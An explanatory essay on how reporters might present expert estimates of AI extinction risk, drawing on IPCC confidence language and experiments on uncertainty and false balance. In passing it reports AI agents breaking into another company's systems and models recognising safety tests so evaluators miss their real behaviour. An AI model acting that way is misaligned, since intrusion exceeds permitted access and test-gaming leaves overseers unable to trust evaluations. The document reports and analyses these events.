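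### Likelihood and confidence

The BBC could rely on the IPCC partly because the IPCC had found a way to report agreement and doubt together. IPCC reports use two scales. The likelihood scale assigns a fixed phrase to each range of probabilities, so "very likely" always means at least 90%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and shows how well supported a finding is, based on the quality and quantity of the evidence and how far the experts and the lines of evidence agree.

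The IPCC's 2021 report uses both scales to estimate how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The "very likely" range is 2 to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and only medium confidence in the upper end. A reader learns that substantial warming is not in serious doubt, but that its size is uncertain by a factor of 2.5.

A p(doom) estimate on its own gives a likelihood but no confidence level. The table translates a few of the estimates already discussed into the IPCC's likelihood phrases, with odd results. It uses the narrowest phrase that fits each estimate and takes Hubinger's "more than 10%" to mean just over 10%.

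| IPCC phrase | Probability | Estimate of extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Yampolskiy, 99.9% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Hubinger, over 10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | AI specialists in the 2022 tournament, 3% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Superforecasters in the same tournament, 0.38% |

The outcomes and deadlines differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But the estimates span almost the whole scale, and a phrase that covers both ends would give readers no information. The words also suit some risks badly. "Researcher thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone within ten years" correctly translates Hubinger's estimate but would have been a very strange headline.

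The IPCC handles such cases better. In its 2021 report, it gave a likely range for sea-level rise by 2100, then warned that a rise approaching two metres under very high emissions "cannot be ruled out" because scientists understand the ice sheets poorly. It labelled that warning "low confidence" and gave no probability. Reporters could describe AI extinction the same way, as a severe outcome that experts can't rule out or assign a reliable probability to.

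### Does AI have an IPCC?

AI reporters who want a referee of their own have three main candidates. The earliest is a 22-word statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Its signatories included Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to *Q&A* (2023), a Columbia Journalism Review interview with the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the statement was so short because the signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat was or how to stop it.

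The statement gives no probability or deadline, so reporters can't learn from it how likely the signatories think extinction is. The same is true of the letter from AI company staff in July 2026. A list of signatures also doesn't show what everyone else thinks. Opponents of the Kyoto climate treaty collected more than 31,000 signatures from people with science degrees, but the scientific consensus was still against them.

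The *International AI Safety Report* is much closer to the IPCC's model. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It reviewed existing research and recommended no policies. The people involved disagree sharply about p(doom). The senior advisers included Hinton; Narayanan, who thinks such estimates are worthless for policy; and Dietterich, who refused to answer the AI Impacts survey. Kapoor was in the writing group.

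Although the report would be hard to dismiss as the work of one camp, it is not a joint declaration. According to a disclaimer, it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, and Bengio has final responsibility for it. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, whereas the countries' nominees gave only technical feedback on this report. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, is not among those countries.

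The newest candidate is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In 2024, UN advisers proposed a body modelled on the IPCC (The Star, *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn*, 2024). The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). The panel explains in its preliminary report (2026) that its task is to document both consensus and disagreement. The members describe that report as a "broad consensus" and don't expect everyone to endorse every point. A full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

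In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the summer's hacks, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to a summary of the brief, it gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) adds that the panel doesn't treat this uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. Few news reports on p(doom) have made both points so briefly. A reporter who kept only the first point would leave readers thinking the panel had found nothing to worry about.

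The brief records that some experts find extinction plausible, that others dismiss it as "highly unlikely", and that no reliable estimate exists. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, described similar disagreement about loss of control. *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, a Guardian article copied on e-mc2.gr, quotes the report's finding that opinion varied "greatly". Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity.

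These assessments are not independent of one another. Bengio signed the 2023 statement, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the panel and were senior advisers to the report.

Officials and editors can also make an assessment sound more or less certain than it is. When the UN panel released its preliminary report in July, Secretary-General António Guterres said that "the science is here" and that nobody could still claim ignorance, according to UN News (2026). That was reasonable for the harms the panel had documented, such as fraud and fake sexual images, but it doesn't apply to extinction, on which the panel's experts disagree. The web page for The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science* has a second title, written for social media, about AI outpacing scientific understanding,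 which fits the report far better. In the report's summary, the panel warns that better AI without better safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it discusses science mainly as something AI has helped.

### Where the comparison fails

A panel like the IPCC doesn't give AI researchers evidence like the IPCC's. Physicists have known since the 1850s that carbon dioxide traps heat. They later predicted that greenhouse gases would warm the surface and cool the upper atmosphere, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Satellites and weather balloons then found the pattern predicted for greenhouse gases. Independent teams have measured the warming on land, at sea and from space. Climate scientists' opinions are worth counting because they rest on this evidence.

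Part of the case for AI risk has now been tested as well. Bengio said in the UN's press release that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: an AI with the wrong goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it to. In the summer of 2026, all three occurred together outside a laboratory. This supports the predictions of such behaviour, but not the remaining steps to extinction, which nobody could safely test.

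Expert estimates vary far more for AI risk than for warming. The top of the IPCC's range for warming is 2.5 times the bottom. In the 2023 study of forecasters who disagreed about AI, the concerned group's median probability was more than 160 times the sceptics'. The comparison is loose because one estimate is a temperature and the other a probability, but the two disagreements would look different in any units.

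A literature count like Cook's wouldn't help much either. Two-thirds of the climate abstracts took no position on human causes of warming, and Cook and colleagues argued that scientists don't bother to restate what everyone in their field accepts. Most machine-learning papers take no position on extinction, but their authors may reject the idea, may never have thought about it or may consider it someone else's subject. Surveys are a better guide to what AI researchers think, but they still measure judgements that people made without a shared body of tests.

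AI also changes faster than anyone can assess it, whereas the greenhouse effect works the same way now as when the IPCC began. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By May, METR put the figure for a new model at over three hours. An editor who followed an AI assessment as faithfully as the BBC followed the IPCC could be out of date within a few months. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose the wrong measures if they act early and may act too late if they wait for proof.

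### Two sides, one analogy

People who fear AI sometimes compare those who don't to climate deniers. Tegmark's Time essay took its title from *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film about an approaching comet. The film's director intended it as a satire on neglect of climate change. In a 2021 paper, Yampolskiy compared what he called AI risk scepticism to other kinds of scientific scepticism. In this version of the analogy, experts have warned of a disaster and complacent people refuse to listen.

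Price gives a more careful version of this argument without mentioning climate. He advises listening to the experts on a new risk and ignoring attacks on their motives unless those attacks bear on their credibility. He thinks *Nature*'s editors went against this advice when they accused people of using extinction as a magician's trick to distract the public. But he also accepts that there are major figures on both sides of the debate about AI risk, which is not true of the causes of climate change.

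Critics of the AI companies give the companies, rather than the doubters, the role the oil industry had in the climate debate. *Nature*'s editors wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms attract investment and weakens the case for regulation. Bender accused what she called "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, bias and energy use. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that companies present their own testing failures as stories about startling machines, and that the UN panel has helped them do it. None of these critics mentions oil companies, but they object to the same thing as critics of the 1998 plan, which is an industry shaping what the public believes about a danger.

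Both versions of the analogy have a serious weakness. Calling someone a denier assumes that the evidence has settled the matter, and for AI extinction it hasn't. The comparison with industry messaging is weak because oil companies spent money to make their product look safer, while several AI companies have warned that theirs might kill everyone. Critics answer that exaggerating a distant danger can draw attention from a present one. But AI companies could profit from reassurance too, and some of their leaders offer it. Huang, for example, whose company sells the chips AI depends on, called Hinton's estimate unscientific.

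The campaign against climate science also left documents, including a budget and a way to measure success. The critics quoted here infer the AI companies' motives from who benefits, so reporters have good reason to look for similar documents about those companies.

### Claims experts accept and claims they dispute

Climate coverage improved when reporters stopped treating "climate change" as one question. They could report that people were causing the warming and still describe an ongoing debate about ice sheets. AI risk also consists of many claims, and experts agree on several. The table gives suggested wording for general readers.

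| Claim | Expert opinion | What a reporter could write |
|---|---|---|
| AI is becoming more capable | Broad agreement | AI keeps getting better at mathematics, programming and working alone, though its abilities are uneven. |
| Safety tests can miss dangers | Broad agreement | AI models can often recognise a test, so testers may not see how they behave in real use. |
| AI agents may break rules | Broad agreement | Nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and some have already broken them. |
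| Today's AI could escape control completely | Judged beyond its abilities in February 2026 | An international assessment found early this year that AI couldn't yet do this, but that the relevant skills were improving. |
| How fast AI will improve by 2030 | Open | Progress could slow down, continue or speed up sharply. |
| AI will cause mass unemployment | Disputed | Economists disagree about how many jobs AI will eventually replace. |
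| AI will cause human extinction | Disputed | Some experts find this plausible and others think it very unlikely. Nobody has a reliable estimate. |

The first two rows and the row on progress follow Bengio and colleagues. The statement about guarantees comes from the UN panel's preliminary report, and the extinction row follows the panel's September brief. The rows on escaping control and on jobs are based on AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a third-party summary. "Broad agreement" here means that a large and varied group let a statement stand in a report they had reviewed, which is a weaker standard than agreement across 97% of a literature.

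A reporter who writes only that "experts disagree about the dangers of AI" suggests that the doubt about extinction applies to everything else in the table. "Scientists warn of AI dangers" can make a disputed prediction sound as well supported as the established findings. Naming the specific claim avoids both mistakes and takes only a few more words.

The same approach works for a single event. It is settled that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, because both companies disclosed it and METR investigated. A commentator who denied it would be like someone denying the football result. People still disagree about what the event means. Tucker and colleagues argue that the agents neither failed nor rebelled, but did what anyone should expect from a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They also object to the panel's language, including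 a passage in which agents "willingly" took a risk for the benefit of the group. In its press release, the panel concedes part of their case by saying that the immediate lesson is the neglect of basic cybersecurity. But it considers the possibility that training leads agents to adopt their own goals a graver concern. A reporter should state the break-in as a fact and attribute each explanation to the people who hold it.

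### What reporters can borrow now

Later climate reporters often quoted a sceptic and then explained why most scientists thought the sceptic was wrong. McAllister and colleagues cite a 2017 study that described this as a shift from balance to interpretation. Reporters covering AI risk don't need a consensus to weigh evidence in this way, and they can question a researcher who puts p(doom) near zero as closely as one who puts it at 10%.

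Reporters can also disclose their sources' interests now, and they should do so for every source. Readers should know if a person who warns of extinction heads an AI company or a safety organisation, or if a person who plays down that risk sells chips. The assessors have interests too. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had also financed AI companies it assessed. Disclosing such interests helps readers decide how carefully to check a claim.

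Reporters can easily adopt the IPCC's confidence language. One could write, "Hubinger puts the chance at more than 10%, but there is little evidence on which to base any estimate, and experts' figures differ enormously." The first clause gives a likelihood, and the rest serves the same purpose as the IPCC's "low confidence". Reporters can also attach each estimate to a scenario. The IPCC gives separate ranges for warming by 2100 rather than one overall forecast, because the outcome depends on what people do. The range is about 1 to 1.8°C if countries cut emissions very quickly and 3.3 to 5.7°C if emissions grow very high. LEAP similarly gives separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress, and reporters could print them together instead of picking one.

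AI reporters can't adopt the part of the climate reform that shut one side out. That would require a consensus like the one on human causes of warming, and none exists in either direction on AI extinction. An editor has no more justification for banning Yudkowsky as an alarmist than for banning LeCun as a denier. The BBC's own guidance kept a place for sceptics in debates about how severe future climate changes would be, which supports hearing both sides on AI extinction, since that question is entirely about the future.

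Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, before there was a consensus on whether people had already changed the climate. The IPCC found a "discernible" human influence three years later. Under one of the convention's articles, which the Boykoffs quote, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone measures against climate change. In December 2002, officials in George W. Bush's administration cited "numerous uncertainties" when they called for a decade of research before any mandatory cuts in emissions.

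Governments in 1992 knew that greenhouse gases would cause some warming, but governments today have no equally well-established knowledge about extinction by AI. Tucker and colleagues suggest holding companies liable for harm their systems have already done, which wouldn't require settling the argument about extinction first. Making companies pay for a break-in might not prevent a catastrophe that left nobody alive to sue, but reporters can cover such proposals without deciding whose p(doom) is right.

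## Experiments on how readers take uncertainty and disagreement

People who advise printing a caveat or a confidence level beside a p(doom) estimate assume that readers will notice it and draw a sensible conclusion. In September 2026 Axios published a journalist's impression that people outside the AI companies were hearing the warnings as "a safety alarm, rather than a probabilistic thought experiment". To measure how readers react, researchers give each person one of several versions of a text at random and compare their answers. Most of these experiments use climate, health or economic statistics, and only a few are about AI.

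### A range around a number

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat.

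Researchers often express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The table gives the pooled results of all four experiments, with readers who saw no caveat as the comparison group.

| Added to the estimate | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
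|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sentence saying it could be higher or lower | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, about 71% of people who read the sentence trusted the number less than the average person who saw no caveat. About 56% of people who saw the range did, and 50% would have meant no effect. Van der Bles and colleagues suspect that a range sounds precise enough to keep readers from taking the caveat as a sign of incompetence. A vague sentence also lets readers imagine an error of any size.

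Some of their other results are useful to anyone writing about estimates:

- Readers hardly noticed how wide a range was. When the researchers halved or doubled it, the number seemed about as uncertain as before.
- Trust in a figure for falling unemployment barely changed when the article gave both the estimate (116,000) and the range (17,000 to 215,000). It fell by about half a point when the article gave only the range.
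- Adding the word "estimated" had no detectable effect. A reporter who writes "an estimated 10% chance of extinction" has probably not warned anyone.
- People who disliked immigration trusted migration figures less, but a range affected their trust no differently from anyone else's.

The researchers also ran an experiment on the BBC News website on 15 October 2019. Visitors saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered a survey. The article gave the rate as 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range found the figure slightly less certain than those who saw the bare number (d = 0.19), but trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about as much. These readers had chosen to answer the survey and already thought well of the statisticians, so a more suspicious audience might react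 differently.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

However, averages can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites research on environmental health risks in which 25–49% of people saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

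### Words in place of numbers

Reporters can avoid numbers by writing that a catastrophe is "unlikely", but readers often misunderstand such words. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages that produced almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences with likelihood phrases from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that the IPCC meant by each phrase. In every sample, the estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC had intended.

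In a study of how readers interpret the IPCC's probability phrases, one group could look up the phrases in the IPCC's table, while the other saw the numbers in the sentence, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news item on the study, 27% of readings matched the IPCC's meaning in the first group and 40% did in the second.

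Budescu partly blames the IPCC, whose ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrower and more extreme than in everyday usage. He recommends changing the definitions and always printing the numbers beside the words.

If people read about AI the same way, replacing a 1% p(doom) with "very unlikely" would make the risk sound higher to many of them, and replacing a 99% p(doom) with "very likely" would make it sound lower. Both changes would move the estimates towards the middle, so experts would seem to agree more than they do. Budescu also warns that exact numbers can suggest false precision.

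### Disagreement among experts

Gustafson and Rice reviewed 68 experiments, published in 48 articles and chapters, with a total of 38,947 participants. They called an effect negative if a message about uncertainty made people believe the scientific claim less, find it less credible or be less willing to act on it.

Disagreement among experts or within the evidence had negative effects in 17 of the 48 publications and positive effects in none. Numerical ranges and probabilities had positive effects in seven publications and negative effects in none. That count of zero is slightly too favorable to ranges, because van der Bles and colleagues found a small loss of trust when they pooled their results. Statements about gaps in knowledge had mixed effects.

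The pattern is less reliable than those counts make it look, because many of the experiments were small and researchers may not have published disappointing results. Gustafson and Rice's own larger study, *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (2019), tested all four kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 people and usually found no effect. Disagreement had some negative effects when the topic was climate change, but not when it was GM food labelling or machinery hazards.

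A negative effect can be a reasonable response by the reader. Gustafson and Rice note that people often average experts' opinions to form a judgement. Someone who reads that one expert puts the risk of extinction at 10% and another puts it near zero might reasonably settle on about 5%. That reader believes the first expert less because the article provided relevant information. The reader is mistaken only if the second expert's opinion is much rarer than the article suggests.

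Readers' existing views also affect how they respond to reports of scientific agreement or disagreement. In an experiment included in the review, Nan and Daily told people that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety. Supporters of vaccines became more supportive, and opponents became less so. Aklin and Urpelainen varied how much expert agreement on environmental policy they reported to people. Reporting more agreement increased support among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among those who didn't, perhaps because they suspected collusion when experts were nearly unanimous. Reports that hundreds of AI company employees agree about a danger might similarly fail to persuade readers who regard such warnings as marketing.

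### False balance and its remedies

The best-known experiments on false balance are about vaccines. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One included claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, two presented only one side, and the fourth was on an unrelated subject. Scientists have found no link, but people who read the balanced article were less certain that there was none and more likely to think experts were divided.

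Reporters might try to prevent this by telling readers how many experts are on each side. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested this approach by giving every participant the exact split of opinion among a panel of leading economists on one of four statements. For the statement on a carbon tax, for example, 93% of the panel agreed, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. Some participants also read a short comment from an economist on each side.

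Among the 393 people in the analysis, those who read the comments distinguished less sharply between issues on which the panel largely agreed and issues on which it was split, even though everyone had the full count. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement on the first kind of issue to guide government policy. Both effects were small, accounting for about 3% and 2% of the variation left after allowing for other factors.

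Koehler found similar effects with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each film, and some also saw extracts from the most positive and most negative reviews. The extracts made people slightly worse at telling widely praised films from those that divided critics (d = 0.29 to 0.59). The largest effect came when participants had to rate each extract, which ensured that they read it. In that version, the extracts lowered people's rating of how far the critics agreed in general from 3.63 to 2.53 (d of about 1.1).

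He also gave people two typical reviews instead of the extremes. That raised perceived agreement to 4.48, well above the rating from people who saw only the counts. Quoting two moderate experts on AI could therefore mislead readers too, by making a divided field look united.

Koehler's economics experiment suggests that false balance matters most for claims that experts accept. On the two issues that divided the economists, the opposing comments made little difference. Expert opinion on extinction by AI is closer to those issues than to the carbon tax, so quoting both LeCun and Yampolskiy may do less harm than critics of balance would expect. Quoting a sceptic could do more harm when experts broadly accept the claim, as they do that safety tests can miss dangers. The comparison is imperfect because the economists agreed or disagreed with a statement, whereas a p(doom) can be anywhere from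 0 to 100%.

People were more inclined to think there was enough agreement for policy when the first comment supported the statement (3.25 against 2.87 on a five-point scale). Koehler tested the order of the comments in several ways and found no other effect, so this one may be chance.

In three experiments on climate change by Imundo and Rapp (2021), contrarian views lowered people's estimates of how much experts agreed, regardless of the contrarian's expertise and even when an article also gave the consensus view. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, readers gave the contrarian less weight when a statement emphasized the broader consensus. Imundo and Rapp recommend such statements because they let reporters include fringe voices without making a settled question look controversial.

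Koehler's results are compatible with Imundo and Rapp's. Koehler showed that opposing quotations still distort opinion when readers know exactly how experts are split, and Imundo and Rapp showed that adding a statement about the weight of evidence is better than presenting the quotations alone. The format may also matter. Koehler cites an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which figures on the split did more to correct beliefs about vaccines when they appeared beside a photograph of scientists from the majority.

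Researchers have also tested consensus messages without a dissenter. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, 163 people read about the consensus on vaccine safety, and a control group of 43 did not. Those who read about it supported vaccines more on average (6.21 against 5.66) and perceived less risk (2.93 against 3.51).

Reporters can't honestly claim a consensus about AI extinction, because there isn't one. They can still give the distribution of opinion, for instance from the ESPAI survey. Koehler's results suggest that readers will give such figures too little weight if two vivid quotations follow.

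### Readers of stories about AI

The largest experiments on AI coverage tested the complaint that extinction stories distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies with 10,800 participants in the US and UK, run between February and June 2024. Participants either read nothing or read five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to make them comparable.

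The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 points in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

Reading about extinction did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms such as bias, misinformation and unemployment. The largest drop in concern was in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. In the larger third study, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction. Even after reading about extinction, people considered it less likely than the immediate harms.

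This is good evidence against one version of the complaint, that worrying about extinction makes readers worry less about other things. But Shendruk and Ball are also concerned about public debate, and an experiment that gives every participant five headlines can't show which stories editors drop, which bills legislators neglect, or what effect months of extinction stories would have.

Stories can make people think a danger is more likely without making them want to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least mobilizing theme in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives.

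A longer discussion may have a stronger effect than headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin raised counterarguments in a conversation of about 35 minutes, followed by audience questions. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

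Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The median could only move in whole bands, so reporting this as a jump from 50% to 70% would exaggerate the change. The mean, calculated from band midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

People new to the subject changed most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. Confidence also rose, especially among the newcomers. Kestin and Soares interpret this as people updating their beliefs and gaining clarity, but it could equally mean that spending an hour on a hard question made newcomers overconfident.

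The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and one of the researchers was the speaker. Some people may also have given the answer they thought he wanted, even though the survey was anonymous. The results show that an interested audience's opinions can change in an hour, but not which part of the evening changed them.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a survey experiment comparing articles that present AI in human terms with articles that don't. It includes a set of "Doomsday" articles to check whether a single reading session can change opinions. In these AI studies, researchers varied the danger, the language or the amount of discussion. They didn't compare a story giving a 1% p(doom) with the same story giving 10%, or test what happens when a second expert disputes the number.

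### Why polls can't settle it

Repeated polls, unlike a single experiment, can track opinion over years. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a forum post, reports that awareness of extinction risk from AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey, conducted before September 2026. That survey had 300 participants, so its margin of error is about five percentage points. The post's author calls the method rough and has little confidence in the exact figure, but thinks the rise is real.

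Comparisons between polls can mislead even when the wording is identical. Kestin and Soares cite two surveys that used the 2023 Center for AI Safety statement, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it. In 2024, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. A reader who saw only the dates and percentages might think concern had collapsed, but the polls sampled very different groups.

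If a pollster had interviewed similar groups in August and October 2026 and found a ten-point rise in fear of extinction, the poll couldn't show how much of the rise came from news about Hubinger's estimate. People would also have heard about the summer's hacks, seen politicians and celebrities react, and perhaps used a more capable chatbot. Asking who had read stories about the estimate wouldn't solve the problem, because people who were already worried are more likely to read them.

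A survey that happened to be under way on 8 September would allow a better comparison, between people interviewed just before Coxon's post and similar people interviewed just after it. Both groups could have known about the hacks, which had occurred earlier. But the comparison still couldn't separate the effects of the news reports from those of the posts themselves, which many people saw directly on X.

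### From unemployment figures to extinction

The table combines the experiments on three things a reporter might add to an estimate. The third is an explanation of how the estimate was made or what its limits are.

| Addition | Are readers better informed? | Do they trust less? | Are they less concerned? | Subjects tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A range | Yes, they see that the number is uncertain | Slightly less trust in the number, hardly any less in its source | Not tested | Economic, wildlife, climate and COVID-19 statistics |
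| A dissenting expert | Often misled when most experts agree | Often | Depends on what most experts say | Climate, vaccines, food, economics, films |
| The basis or limits of an estimate | Not clear | Mixed results, sometimes more trust | Not clear | Cancer research, earthquakes |

A dissenting expert can raise or lower readers' concern, depending on what most experts say. A dissenter makes readers more worried about vaccines, which most experts say are safe, and is likely to make them less worried about climate change, which most experts say is dangerous. No such majority exists on extinction by AI, so the effect may depend on which opinion the article presents as the main one. Quoting a sceptic at the end of a story about Hubinger would probably reassure readers, while quoting Hubinger at the end of a story about LeCun would probably alarm them.

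The results on ranges are the hardest to apply to AI. Unemployment in Britain had a true value, and statisticians could calculate how far off their estimate was likely to be. Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about the future, and their experiments cover only the first kind. Hinton's "10% to 20%" has the same format as the BBC's "between 3.7% and 4.1%", but it is not based on a survey or calculation. If readers trust a range because it sounds precise, they may have more confidence in Hinton's estimate than he does.

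The unemployment range, from 17,000 to 215,000, was unusually wide, with a top about 13 times its bottom. Experts' p(doom) estimates can be much further apart, with LeCun's under 0.01% and Yampolskiy's 99.99% differing by a factor of about 10,000. Readers who don't react when a range doubles may not appreciate how large that gap is. They may also see it as a dispute rather than a margin of error, in which case the experiments on disagreement are a better guide to their reaction.

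Evidence on explaining limitations comes closer to the case of p(doom). Nakayachi, Johnson and Koketsu, whose study Gustafson and Rice include, found that people trusted scientists more when an estimate of earthquake risk came with an explanation of its limitations. Like an AI catastrophe, an earthquake can't be predicted exactly, although seismologists have long records of past earthquakes. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students read news about cancer research. The students considered scientists and journalists more trustworthy when the scientist who had done the research was the one to point out its limitations, and they didn't consider the scientist any less expert.

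Scribner did something similar when he kept Hinton's own warning beside the estimate. Evidence from cancer news suggests that readers might trust both men more for it. But one reader might take the warning to mean that the true risk could be well above or below 20%, and another that the risk is nothing to worry about. Questions about trust can't distinguish these readers, so a useful experiment would also measure their own risk estimates and whether they think governments should act.

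An experiment could compare four versions of a news story about a researcher's 10% p(doom) estimate: the number alone, the number with the researcher's admission that it is a guess, the number with a dissenting expert, and the number with survey results. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the −0.15 found for ranges, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 700 readers per version (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.15²). Hoes and Gilardi's largest study had 4,800 participants, more than the 2,800 this experiment would need.
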